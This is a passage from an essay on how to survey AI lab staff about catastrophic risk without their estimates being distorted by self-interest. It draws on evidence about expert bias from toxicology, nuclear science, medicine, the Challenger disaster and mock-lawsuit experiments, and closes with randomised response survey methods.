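Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The result is weak evidence about the leading labs, since "AI workers" could include almost anyone in the business and a concern about accuracy might be trivial.

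The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports AI staff with safety concerns, has surveyed people at the leading labs. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave early results in 2025 in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About 55% of respondents did not know that their company had a whistleblowing policy, although the company said it had one. None were confident that the government would understand their concerns or act on them. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes a respondent who expected official complaints to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

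About half the respondents also had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks. This weakens the argument that insiders' estimates deserve trust because insiders know more. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, recalled a former OpenAI employee saying that secrecy was so strict that people often couldn't tell the person at the next desk what they were working on. Some staff may therefore know little more about their lab's overall safety than a well-informed outsider. But the initiative recruited respondents through its own contacts and a public appeal, and people who agree to answer questions about whistleblowing may be unusually worried or distrustful.

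A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them and how companies handle complaints. Every question is optional, including the one about employer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but the report won't estimate an own-lab effect because the organisers promise not to compare or rank companies. The promise is meant to reassure respondents that their answers can neither help nor hurt their employer. A round-robin survey could not offer that reassurance.

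The survey also illustrates how hard it is to keep respondents anonymous while excluding impostors. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but elsewhere on the same page it says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, a contradiction that staff who worry about being identified are the most likely to notice.

### Do companies gain by sounding dangerous?

Some people read the September exchange the opposite way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". The post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Warning that a technology might end the world implies that it is powerful, and admitting the danger may make a company seem more trustworthy. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and talented staff, and give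 a company more influence over regulation.

If this reading is right, public estimates of the total risk are too high. The most profitable message would be that AI is very dangerous and that the speaker's company is the careful one. Self-serving optimism about one's own lab would produce the same message, so public statements alone can't show whether the motive is profit or the cause is optimism. Hubinger's post fits only half of this message, since admitting that the company has no plan is unlikely to help it sell shares.

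Other evidence counts against the marketing explanation. Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt" and gave up Anthropic shares that would have gained value from one. OpenAI staff had also given high estimates in Bensinger's 2021 survey, five years before the planned share sale, and the survey did not publish their names.

Raising alarm can also hurt an AI company. The writer Cal Newport responded to the posts with open hostility in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. A company might still misjudge this harm or accept it for the publicity.

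Confidential answers would better test whether the alarm is marketing. If it is, staff should give lower estimates in private than in public, but Coxon's account of his senior colleagues implies that their private estimates would be higher.

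## Experts' judgements of their own hazards in other fields

Research on how experts' views of risk relate to who employs them goes back further in other fields than in AI. Experts who work for an industry usually judge its hazards to be smaller than other experts do. The gap is often large, but differences in training and in who chooses to work for the industry could explain much of it.

### Employers and scientific judgement

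Toxicologists study the harm that chemicals do, and they rely heavily on animal tests. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared American toxicologists with the public. Its questionnaire included the statement that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. It also included a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated both statements in a follow-up survey in Canada in 1993, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) did the same in Britain in 1994. The table shows the share of toxicologists who agreed.

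| Country and statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada: the same | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain: the same | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| Canada: animals are reliable predictors in general | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Britain: the same | 52% | 37% | 50% |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least likely to accept that a cancer finding in animals applies to humans. The surveys had 170 respondents in the United States, 150 in Canada and 312 in Britain. With so few people in each group, the Canadian and British gaps could each be due to chance, but chance is less likely to have produced the same pattern three times.

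British industry toxicologists were 15 percentage points more likely than academics to trust animal tests in general, but 10 points less likely to trust one that had found cancer. This looks like motivated reasoning, since a general distrust of animal tests can't explain it.

There is also a legitimate scientific reason to treat the two statements differently, because animal studies use very high doses and some chemicals cause tumours only at such doses. About 86% of the British toxicologists agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate human risk for this reason. Toxicologists in industry had more experience of testing chemicals, so they may have seen more false alarms. Industry also had a smaller share of women (23%, against 38% of the British academics), and women in these surveys generally saw more risk than men did. But even if women had been 20 percentage points more likely than men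 to accept the cancer statement, the difference in the share of women would explain only about three points of the ten-point gap.

The British survey also asked about 29 separate hazards. Academics were much more likely than industry staff to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and workplace chemicals, which is consistent with self-interest. However, the gap was similar for suntanning and alcohol, which chemical and drug companies have little reason to defend, and pesticides in food did not show a large gap, although many companies sell pesticides. Some of the difference is therefore probably a general tendency among industry staff to see less danger, which a round-robin survey would separate from leniency towards one's own employer.

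Nuclear scientists show a similar pattern. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, appear to describe the same survey. It covered Colorado and New Mexico and had good response rates of 67% and 75%. Only 25% of the scientists thought permanent storage of nuclear waste posed "a lot of" or "extreme" risk, compared with 56% of the public. If the survey had compared only scientists with the public, readers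 could easily have taken this gap as evidence of professional bias, though scientists' greater knowledge could also explain it.

*From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) compared 872 scientists at four US national laboratories with 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has often criticised nuclear programmes. All had at least a master's degree. When asked how low doses of radiation affect cancer, 70% of the laboratory scientists and 48% of the Union's members chose the least worrying answer, that doses below some threshold do minimal harm. An official review in 2005 found stronger support for the view that harm rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. By that standard, many people in both groups were too optimistic, but a larger share of the laboratory scientists were.

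Selection could explain the difference instead, since people who fear radiation are more likely to join the Union and less likely to work at a nuclear laboratory. Barke and colleagues also mention the influence of peers and the interests of the organisations. Their study also gives a reason not to treat low estimates of danger as a wish for weak rules. Among scientists who gave definite answers, 53% at the laboratories and 50% in the Union recommended a safety standard based on a model that implied more danger than the one they believed. Fewer than 1% of either group recommended a standard less cautious than their beliefs implied.

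The largest gap comes from a small study of scientists' views on genetically modified (GM) crops. In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007) interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists and had each rank 36 statements by how strongly they agreed or disagreed. Statistical analysis of the rankings revealed two main views. One emphasised that the environmental effects of GM crops are unpredictable, and the other that the crops are useful and no riskier in kind than conventional ones. Of the 17 scientists with funding from the GM industry, 16 held the favourable view, compared with 9 of the 39 with purely public funding.

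That is a gap of 71 percentage points, but it shrinks when we compare similar people. None of the 13 ecologists held the favourable view, and none of them had industry funding, so discipline explains part of the gap. The molecular biologists make a fairer comparison:

| Molecular biologists | Favourable | Emphasised unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| Employed by the GM industry | 10 | 0 |
| At a university, with some GM industry funding | 5 | 1 |
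| At a university, with public funding only | 7 | 3 |
| At an independent foundation, with public funding | 0 | 4 |

The gap between molecular biologists with and without industry money is 44 points overall but only 13 points at universities, where one person changing sides could erase it. The university comparison leaves out industry employees, who have the most at stake, so the small gap doesn't show that money has little effect. But the four scientists at the foundation all researched risks, and people who worry about GM crops may seek out such jobs. Kvakkestad and colleagues acknowledge that either recruitment or workplace influence could explain the pattern.

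Four plant breeders at a conventional seed company also stressed unpredictability, while two at universities took the favourable view. The company's products compete with GM crops, so self-interest could have made its staff more worried about them. Six people provide only weak evidence of this, but there is a similar suspicion that AI lab staff overrate the danger from competitors.

### Doctors and drug promotion

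None of these surveys asked scientists to compare themselves with others in the same position. Doctors have answered such a question about drug companies, which try to influence what doctors prescribe with gifts, lunches and sales visits.

Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 105 of the 117 junior doctors in one American hospital training programme. Of these, 61% said that drug promotion did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought that other physicians were equally unaffected. At least 45% must therefore have believed that promotion influenced other physicians but not themselves. The doctors' behaviour gives some reason to doubt their self-knowledge, because all 13 who considered free conference lunches inappropriate had accepted them.

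Part of the gap may come from the wording. Someone who thinks promotion sways four doctors in ten can consistently say that it sways "other physicians" but not them. If everyone reasoned this way and six in ten were immune, the survey would find a large gap without any bias. The junior doctors may also have been right that they were less influenced than older colleagues who had dealt with sales representatives for years.

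A survey of Libyan doctors, reported in *What do Libyan doctors perceive as the benefits, ethical issues and influences*, avoids some of this problem because it asked about the size of the influence. About 38% of the 608 respondents said promotion had a major influence on doctors in general, and 20% said it had a major influence on themselves. This 18-point gap is much smaller than the American one, though differences between the countries may explain that as much as the wording does. But 121 of the doctors who saw a major influence on the profession saw little or none on themselves, while only about 13, judging by the totals, saw a major influence on themselves but little or none on the profession.

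*Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* reviewed 15 other studies and found that physicians almost always believed that sales visits could influence their colleagues but not themselves. In one survey described in the review, 36% of trainee eye doctors said they had changed their prescribing because of information from sales representatives, but 77% said they had done so because free samples were available. People may find it easier to admit a particular change in behaviour than to accept that someone influenced them. In a Turkish survey described in *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*, nearly two thirds of 446 physicians thought promotion did not affect their prescribing, although nearly half reported seeing sales representatives every day.

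The doctors' answers are the closest match to the comparison between one's own lab and others, and they resemble the Swedish researchers' flattering views of their own ethics. But the doctors were judging their resistance to influence, not the danger of their work. The equivalent in AI would be an engineer who thinks that owning company shares biases colleagues' risk estimates but not their own. That engineer's estimate could still be accurate, so the doctors' answers suggest a reason for bias in AI surveys but don't show how large the bias would be.

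Steinman and colleagues also found that more than two thirds of the junior doctors supported rules on contact with the industry. People can evidently favour regulation while believing they don't need it themselves, so AI experts' support for regulation is weak evidence that their estimates of their own lab's risk are unbiased.

### When insiders give numbers

Attitude surveys can't show by what factor insiders underestimate a risk. Two disputes over accident probabilities come closer to doing so, although each involves only a few people.

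After the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven were lost in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the estimates he had collected of the chance of losing the vehicle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers the low ones. Both groups were insiders judging the same machine, yet their estimates differed by a factor of up to 1,000.

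These judgements could be checked against a record. A safety officer had found that 121 of almost 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate for a modern rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the record came from unmanned rockets. They also treated the need for safety as evidence of it, arguing that a vehicle with people on board must have a success rate very close to 100%.

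Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then would have been 22% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about 1 in 4,000 at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, which is roughly in line with the engineers' estimate and far above the managers'.

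Feynman questioned the engineers after the accident, so hindsight may have raised their estimates. But the record of earlier rockets supports those estimates, and hindsight can't explain why the managers' figure was so low. Feynman concluded that NASA's management "exaggerates the reliability of its product, to the point of fantasy", and offered two possible reasons, though the estimates alone can't show which is right. Managers may have wanted to reassure the government to secure funds, which would be reporting distortion. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers, in which case the error came at least partly from ignorance.

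The NASA estimates fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, since the people who knew the hardware best were less confident than the managers one step removed from it. An outsider who asked NASA for a single estimate would have missed this disagreement.

The second dispute concerned experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health specialist Thomas Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium on such work, estimated the chance of a laboratory accident starting a pandemic. They used American records of infections among laboratory staff to put the chance of an infection at 0.2% per year for each high-containment laboratory, and assumed a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

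In 2015 the virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had done experiments of this kind, replied that the risk there was less than one accident in 33 billion years. The two sides' figures differ by a factor of more than a million. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used the average record of many laboratories working with other pathogens, while Fouchier started from his own laboratory's special precautions and counted each as a further reduction in the risk.

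Fouchier had inside knowledge, and a laboratory with extra safeguards may well be ten or a hundred times safer than average, but a factor of a million is much harder to believe. Multiplying the effects of several precautions gives the right answer only if their failures are independent, and one careless worker or faulty procedure can defeat several at once. The calculation may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, and that the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per year if it does. The overall risk is then at least one in a million per year, about 33,000 times Fouchier's upper limit.

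The outsiders were not neutral either, because a high estimate strengthened their case for a moratorium. No accident record could settle this dispute the way the shuttle's flights eventually settled the one about its risk. The size of the gap therefore doesn't measure either side's bias, but it shows how far apart experts can be when one side calculates from past accidents and the other from its own safeguards.

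### What carries over to AI

Uncertainty is one reason to expect a similar bias in AI. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the American toxicology survey by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, calls the difference between toxicologists with different employers "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". Where evidence is ambiguous, people have more room to reach the conclusion they prefer. AI catastrophe is more ambiguous than any of these hazards because it has no base rate, meaning no record of how often it has happened. NASA's managers at least had a record of thousands of rocket flights, though they could ignore it. But uncertainty also leaves more room for honest disagreement, so a gap of the same size between groups of experts would be weaker evidence of bias in AI than in rocketry.

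Scientists employed by regulators gave toxicology a comparison group outside both industry and the universities. Their answers to the cancer statement were closer to those of academics than to those of industry scientists, which makes it harder to dismiss the gap between academia and industry as academic alarmism. AI surveys rarely have a large comparison group of this kind.

The tendency for industry staff to see less danger may not hold for AI. Company and university researchers gave the same median estimate of catastrophe in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and safety leaders such as Evan Hubinger say openly that AI could kill everyone. The closest parallel to the toxicology results is the UCL finding that researchers in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much. A general statement like this might reveal differences in attitude that a question about extinction misses.

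The toxicologists' selective doubt is a more promising pattern to look for. An AI lab's staff might accept a safety test in principle but question its relevance when their own model fails. Researchers could describe the same failed test to all the staff, telling a random half that the model came from their own lab and the rest that it came from a rival. If staff found the result less convincing when they thought the model was their own, general scepticism about the test could not explain the difference. Real knowledge of their lab's model might still justify their doubt, so the experiment would work best with an invented model.

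The shuttle estimates suggest that surveys should also record each respondent's role, because engineers and executives at the same lab may disagree, though not necessarily in the same direction as at NASA. Samuel Marks's impression was that senior employees at Anthropic were more worried than junior ones, which would be the reverse of what Feynman found.

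## Experiments on reducing self-serving judgement

People choose their employers, so a survey can't easily separate the effect of a job on their judgement from the beliefs they already held. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random and giving both sides the same evidence. If the two sides then predict different outcomes, neither selection nor inside knowledge can explain the difference, and at least one side must be wrong.

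### Taking sides in a lawsuit

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, a mock lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Students of law and public policy worked in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and one as the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case and knew that a Texas judge had read them and decided on an award. The experimenters kept the judge's figure, $30,560, secret until the end.

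Each student guessed the judge's award and earned an extra $1 if the guess was within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied. The real stakes were small, since $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth $1 in cash, according to Autor's (2006) lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*.

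*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in a series of experiments that assigned people the role of plaintiff or defendant, the plaintiffs' guesses of the award were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'. The 1995 experiment tested whether knowing one's side distorts how one reads the evidence. Some students learned their side before they read the testimony. Others learned it only after they had read the testimony, guessed the award and judged what would be fair. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) reports that pairs who knew their sides from the start disagreed more about the award, took longer to settle and failed to settle more often.

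If having a side causes bias, people who formed a view before they had a side were bound to disagree less, since they had no side to favour yet. The settlement result is more interesting because everyone had a side by the time they negotiated, yet these people still found it easier to agree. People seem to partly keep an unbiased first judgement even after they acquire a reason to abandon it.

That result looks less secure since Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their sides early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful because the results were mostly in the same direction as the original ones.

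There is better evidence that taking a side distorts predictions. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise with 391 law students, who argued a real insider trading case before a mock Supreme Court. Afterwards, more than 50% of students assigned to the government's side predicted the government would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those assigned to the other side. Students who played the judge fell in between. Most students had known their side for only about 40 minutes.

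One group had been assigned its side five days earlier, and its gap was smaller. The comparison is weak because that group's semester also differed in other ways, such as the reading material. But it gives no reason to assume that bias keeps growing with each year an engineer spends at a lab.

### Judging a lab without its name

Delaying when people learn which side they are on works only if they don't already know. Babcock and colleagues point out that in a real accident everybody knows from the outset who was on the motorcycle. AI staff likewise know where they work, but survey designers can hide which lab they are judging.

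The organisers would write a standard, anonymous description of each lab's practices, covering which tests it runs before release, who can stop a training run, how it protects its models from theft and how it reports incidents. Staff would estimate the chance of a defined incident at each lab from the description alone. The organisers would then reveal the labs' names and let staff revise their estimates.

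Suppose lab A's staff read a description of their lab without its name and estimate a 5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe, then lower their estimate to 2% when they learn the name. The drop could come from favouritism or from true information that the description left out. The organisers can ask the staff which facts prompted the change, check those facts, and see whether they also lower outsiders' estimates.

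Many staff would recognise their own lab from its description, and a description vague enough to prevent this might leave out whatever makes the lab safe or dangerous. The survey should therefore ask respondents to guess which lab each description refers to, so that analysts can look separately at those who guessed wrong.

The other difficulty is that experts tend to stick to their first answer. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (Whitehead and Curtis, 2022) describes a study in which six experts interpreted underground images of an oil and gas reservoir. When they later received much more data, they changed their interpretations very little, and two changed nothing. This tendency is useful if the first answer is unbiased, as the blind estimate should be. But it could stop staff from correcting a blind estimate they have good reason to think is wrong.

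### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues tested a remedy for people who already know their side. They ran the mock lawsuit with 98 business students, who all knew their roles before reading the file. In 23 of the 49 pairs, both students then read a short passage explaining that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses of their own case, then wrote down the weaknesses of theirs.

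| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average number of five-minute rounds | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The remaining gap of $4,676 is small enough to be due to chance. However, 49 pairs are too few to measure precisely how much listing weaknesses helped. Judging by the paper's margins of error, it could have reduced the gap by as little as $3,000 or as much as $31,000.

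A larger study found a more limited benefit. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, assigned 468 students from 12 American law schools to opposite sides of a personal injury case and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their side. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would decide, even among students who strongly disliked ambiguity and were more biased to begin with. But it did not remove the bias in their views of what settlement would be fair. If AI staff respond similarly, listing dangers might improve their estimates of how likely an accident is, but not their judgements of whether the risk is acceptable.

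More worryingly, in a study described by Stark and Milyavsky, researchers could not reproduce the method's benefit with practising lawyers who were predicting the outcomes of their own cases. The researchers suggested that people may resist such exercises more when they have invested more in the outcome. AI staff are probably more like these lawyers than like students who have just been assigned a role. However, Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study of business students who were overconfident about how many job offers they would get and how soon. Thinking of reasons they might be wrong reduced their overconfidence, even though they had a personal stake in the outcome.

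A survey could ask staff to list the ways their lab might cause a given incident before they estimate its probability. In the lawsuit experiment, thinking about the weaknesses of their own case lowered plaintiffs' guesses and raised defendants', which brought the two sides closer together. But in a survey about disasters, listing ways things could go wrong raises everyone's estimates, including those that were already right. A higher estimate after the exercise therefore doesn't prove that it corrected a bias.

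The organisers should instead have respondents list possible failures for every lab they rate, and check whether the own-lab effect shrinks. In the earlier example of three labs, self-ratings averaged 4% and outsiders' ratings 7%. If the lists raised these averages to 6% and 7.5%, the gap would fall from three points to one and a half, which would suggest that staff had been overlooking dangers at their own lab in particular. If the averages rose to 6% and 9% instead, both groups would be more alarmed, but the gap would still be three points and the favouritism would be unchanged.

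Staff should also see one another's lists, because specialists tend to notice what they already know about. Whitehead and Curtis describe an experiment in which 412 geoscientists interpreted an artificial image of rock layers. Only 21% identified the correct geological setting, and participants' answers tended to match their specialities. One person with more than 15 years' experience of a particular kind of fault saw only that kind. Similarly, an AI lab's security staff might think of theft and forget about models that pursue the wrong goals, while its alignment researchers might think of those models and forget about theft.

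### Warnings don't help

The experiments give little hope that simply warning respondents about the bias would work. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a version of the mock lawsuit in which students read a paragraph about self-serving bias and took a short test to show that they had understood it. Landeo reports that this changed neither the gap between the two sides' guesses nor the settlement rate. According to Babcock and colleagues, students who knew about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

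In another version, students wrote an essay arguing their opponent's case. This shifted their expectations slightly in the wrong direction and didn't help them settle. It is unclear why this failed when listing one's own weaknesses worked. Perhaps people who write an opponent's argument also think of replies to it.

Reminders to be neutral have done no better. Spamann told a random half of the students in two semesters that they were no longer advocates and should answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but this had no detectable effect. Only some of the 391 students took part in this test, so it could have missed a small benefit. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier research in which instructions to weigh the evidence fairly also failed, but instructions to consider the opposite view worked. A survey of AI staff therefore shouldn't rely on an opening request to be objective.

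The psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues call people's failure to see their own biases the bias blind spot. Most people think others are biased but they themselves are fair, and learning about biases does little to change this. The American junior doctors who thought drug promotion influenced their colleagues but not themselves are one example. Whitehead and Curtis likewise conclude that experts don't correct their own biases and that no existing method reliably reduces them.

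People see bias in others more easily than in themselves, and a survey might be able to use this. The organisers could ask staff at lab A to predict how outsiders will rate lab A's risk, and how staff at labs B and C will rate their own labs. Suppose lab A's staff put their own lab's risk at 2%, and outsiders put it at 5%. If the staff correctly predict the 5%, they know that outsiders disagree, and the organisers can ask what they think outsiders are missing. If they predict 2%, they don't realise that their view is unusual, and seeing the outsiders' answers might change their minds.

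None of the mock lawsuit experiments tested this instruction. The essay experiment also gives some reason for caution, since thinking about the opponent's point of view made self-serving judgement slightly worse. Predictions of outsiders' ratings are more useful for working out why staff and outsiders disagree than for correcting the staff's estimates.

### Private answers and payment for accuracy

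In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people who defend their side know they are exaggerating. They gave participants a reason to take sides in public and then a reason to be accurate in private.

In one of their experiments, 112 people took part in groups of four, as the buyer of a company, the seller, and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about the company. The advisers wrote reports for their clients, who then negotiated a price. Each adviser also wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and was told to make it as impartial as possible. Advisers earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors.

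| Average answer, in millions of dollars | Buyers' advisers | Sellers' advisers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a buyer should consider paying (public) | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| Least a seller should consider accepting (public) | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| Value of the company (private) | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |

The private gap was as wide as the public ones. The three gaps aren't strictly comparable because the questions differ slightly, but there is no sign that the advisers dropped their bias in private. In a second experiment with another 112 people, every adviser received the same fixed fee, and the private gap was $5.2 million.

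Anonymity alone can't remove self-serving optimism from surveys of AI staff. The advisers faced no penalty for honest private valuations and were paid more for them, but they still favoured their clients. They must largely have believed their biased valuations. Anonymity would still protect AI staff who speak frankly, but their estimates of the risk could be sincere and still too low.

This conclusion is less certain because the advisers always wrote their public reports first and may have carried the same arguments over into their private answers. An extra $3 may also have been too little to make them start again. But a larger payment has failed too. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) studied people who played prosecutor or defence counsel in a simulated criminal case. Stark and Milyavsky report that offering €100 for correctly predicting the court's ruling did not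 reduce the bias. In any case, survey organisers could not pay AI staff for accurate estimates of human extinction.

The advisers were also poor judges of their own bias. Those who worked for buyers thought that their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the second experiment, advisers could bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. About 57% took the bet, although only 25% of the valuations were that close. So asking AI staff to estimate their own bias and then subtracting it would not help, and their confidence would be a poor guide to whose answers deserve more weight.

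Advisers' loyalty to their clients seemed to matter more than how they were paid. In the first of these experiments, some advisers received a fixed fee, some were paid according to their client's result, and some had the prospect of more work from the client. The type of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, and even advisers on a fixed fee favoured their clients. With only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the results suggest that excluding staff who own shares would not be enough to produce an unbiased panel. Former lab staff may not be neutral either. Spamann notes that this kind of bias can persist after people leave the role that caused it.

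Professionals make self-serving judgements too. Moore and colleagues also gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five difficult, hypothetical cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the title of the consent form mentioned bias. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

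### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Scientific journals and financial regulators often require people to declare their interests so that readers can allow for them, but this can backfire. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins for people who then had to guess it. The guessers earned more for accuracy, but advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the guess was high. These advisers inflated their estimates, and the guessers' answers were far too high. Telling the guessers about the conflict did not make the advisers more honest, and it made the problem worse. Cain's later doctoral dissertation examines the shortcomings of disclosure, including which settings make them better or worse.

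The advisers in the coin experiment had a financial reason to mislead, which many survey respondents don't. But an AI engineer who wants the public to stay calm, and who knows that readers will adjust a lab employee's estimate upward, has a similar reason to give a lower one. Surveys should therefore ask about employers, shares and past jobs after the risk questions. The organisers should also use the answers to compare groups themselves, because publishing each estimate beside a list of interests leaves readers to guess how large a correction to make.

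### From mock trials to AI labs

All these survey instructions are extrapolations from experiments in which most participants were students or paid volunteers, and the stakes were usually a few dollars or part of a course grade. Participants also judged questions that had an answer, such as the size of a judge's award, and faced an opponent with the opposite interest. Nobody knows the right answer about AI catastrophe, and an AI lab's staff have no opponents with an equal reason to exaggerate the danger.

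Higher stakes might not make people more careful. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of some 2,000 civil trials in California. In 61% of cases, plaintiffs did worse at trial than if they had accepted the settlement they turned down, and defendants did so in 24%. Lawyers' experience made no difference to these rates. Some of these people were unlucky, and the study included only disputes that went to trial, which probably involved the most overconfident parties. Still, experienced lawyers with a lot to lose made the same kind of mistake as the students.

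The best way to find out whether the instructions work on AI staff is to test them in a survey of AI staff. A random half of the respondents could list possible failures before rating the labs, and the other half could do so afterwards. Suppose the gap between a respondent's ratings of their own lab and of its rivals has a standard deviation of eight percentage points, and listing failures first narrows the average gap by one and a half points. The survey would then need about 450 staff in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A smaller survey could reliably detect only a larger effect, so the instruction might still work even if such a survey found no improvement.

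## Confidential, indirect and rewarded questions

AI staff who think their own lab is dangerous have reasons to keep quiet, since they could lose money, friends or a job by speaking up. To reduce this reporting distortion, survey organisers can try to protect such people by hiding who gave an answer or what it means, or they can reward honesty.

### Anonymity in a small lab

Leaving out names protects people only if nothing else in their answers identifies them. Suppose a lab has 400 staff, and the questionnaire asks for each person's team, seniority and years at the company. With ten teams, four levels of seniority and three bands of years, there are 120 combinations, an average of about three people each. Staff aren't spread evenly, so many will be the only person with their combination. A manager who saw the raw data could identify the answers of the only senior engineer who joined the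 security team last year.

Published summaries can also reveal individual answers. If a report says that all six members of a safety team put the risk above 10%, readers know that each member gave an answer above 10%.

Organisers can ask for fewer details, merge small groups and publish nothing about groups of fewer than, say, ten people. An outside organisation can hold the raw answers so that no lab sees them. But each detail they leave out rules out a comparison, such as the one between engineers and managers, and a round-robin survey still has to ask people where they work.

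People may also lie when nobody can trace their answers. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a survey that asked university alumni about poor grades, which researchers could check against official records. False denials were most common when an interviewer asked the questions by telephone, but remained common in automated telephone and online surveys.

### Letting chance hide the answer

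Randomised response can protect people even if somebody finds out who gave which answer. *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013) credits Warner with introducing the method in 1965 to estimate how many people have a sensitive trait.

Suppose the organisers want to know what share of a lab's staff privately put the chance of a serious incident there above 5%. Each respondent draws the statement "I put the chance above 5%" with probability p, and otherwise draws "I do not put the chance above 5%". They answer yes if the statement is true of them and no if it isn't, without revealing which one they drew.

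Let π be the share of staff who really put the chance above 5%, and λ the share who answer yes. A yes can come from a worried person who drew the first statement or an unworried person who drew the other one:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimate:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

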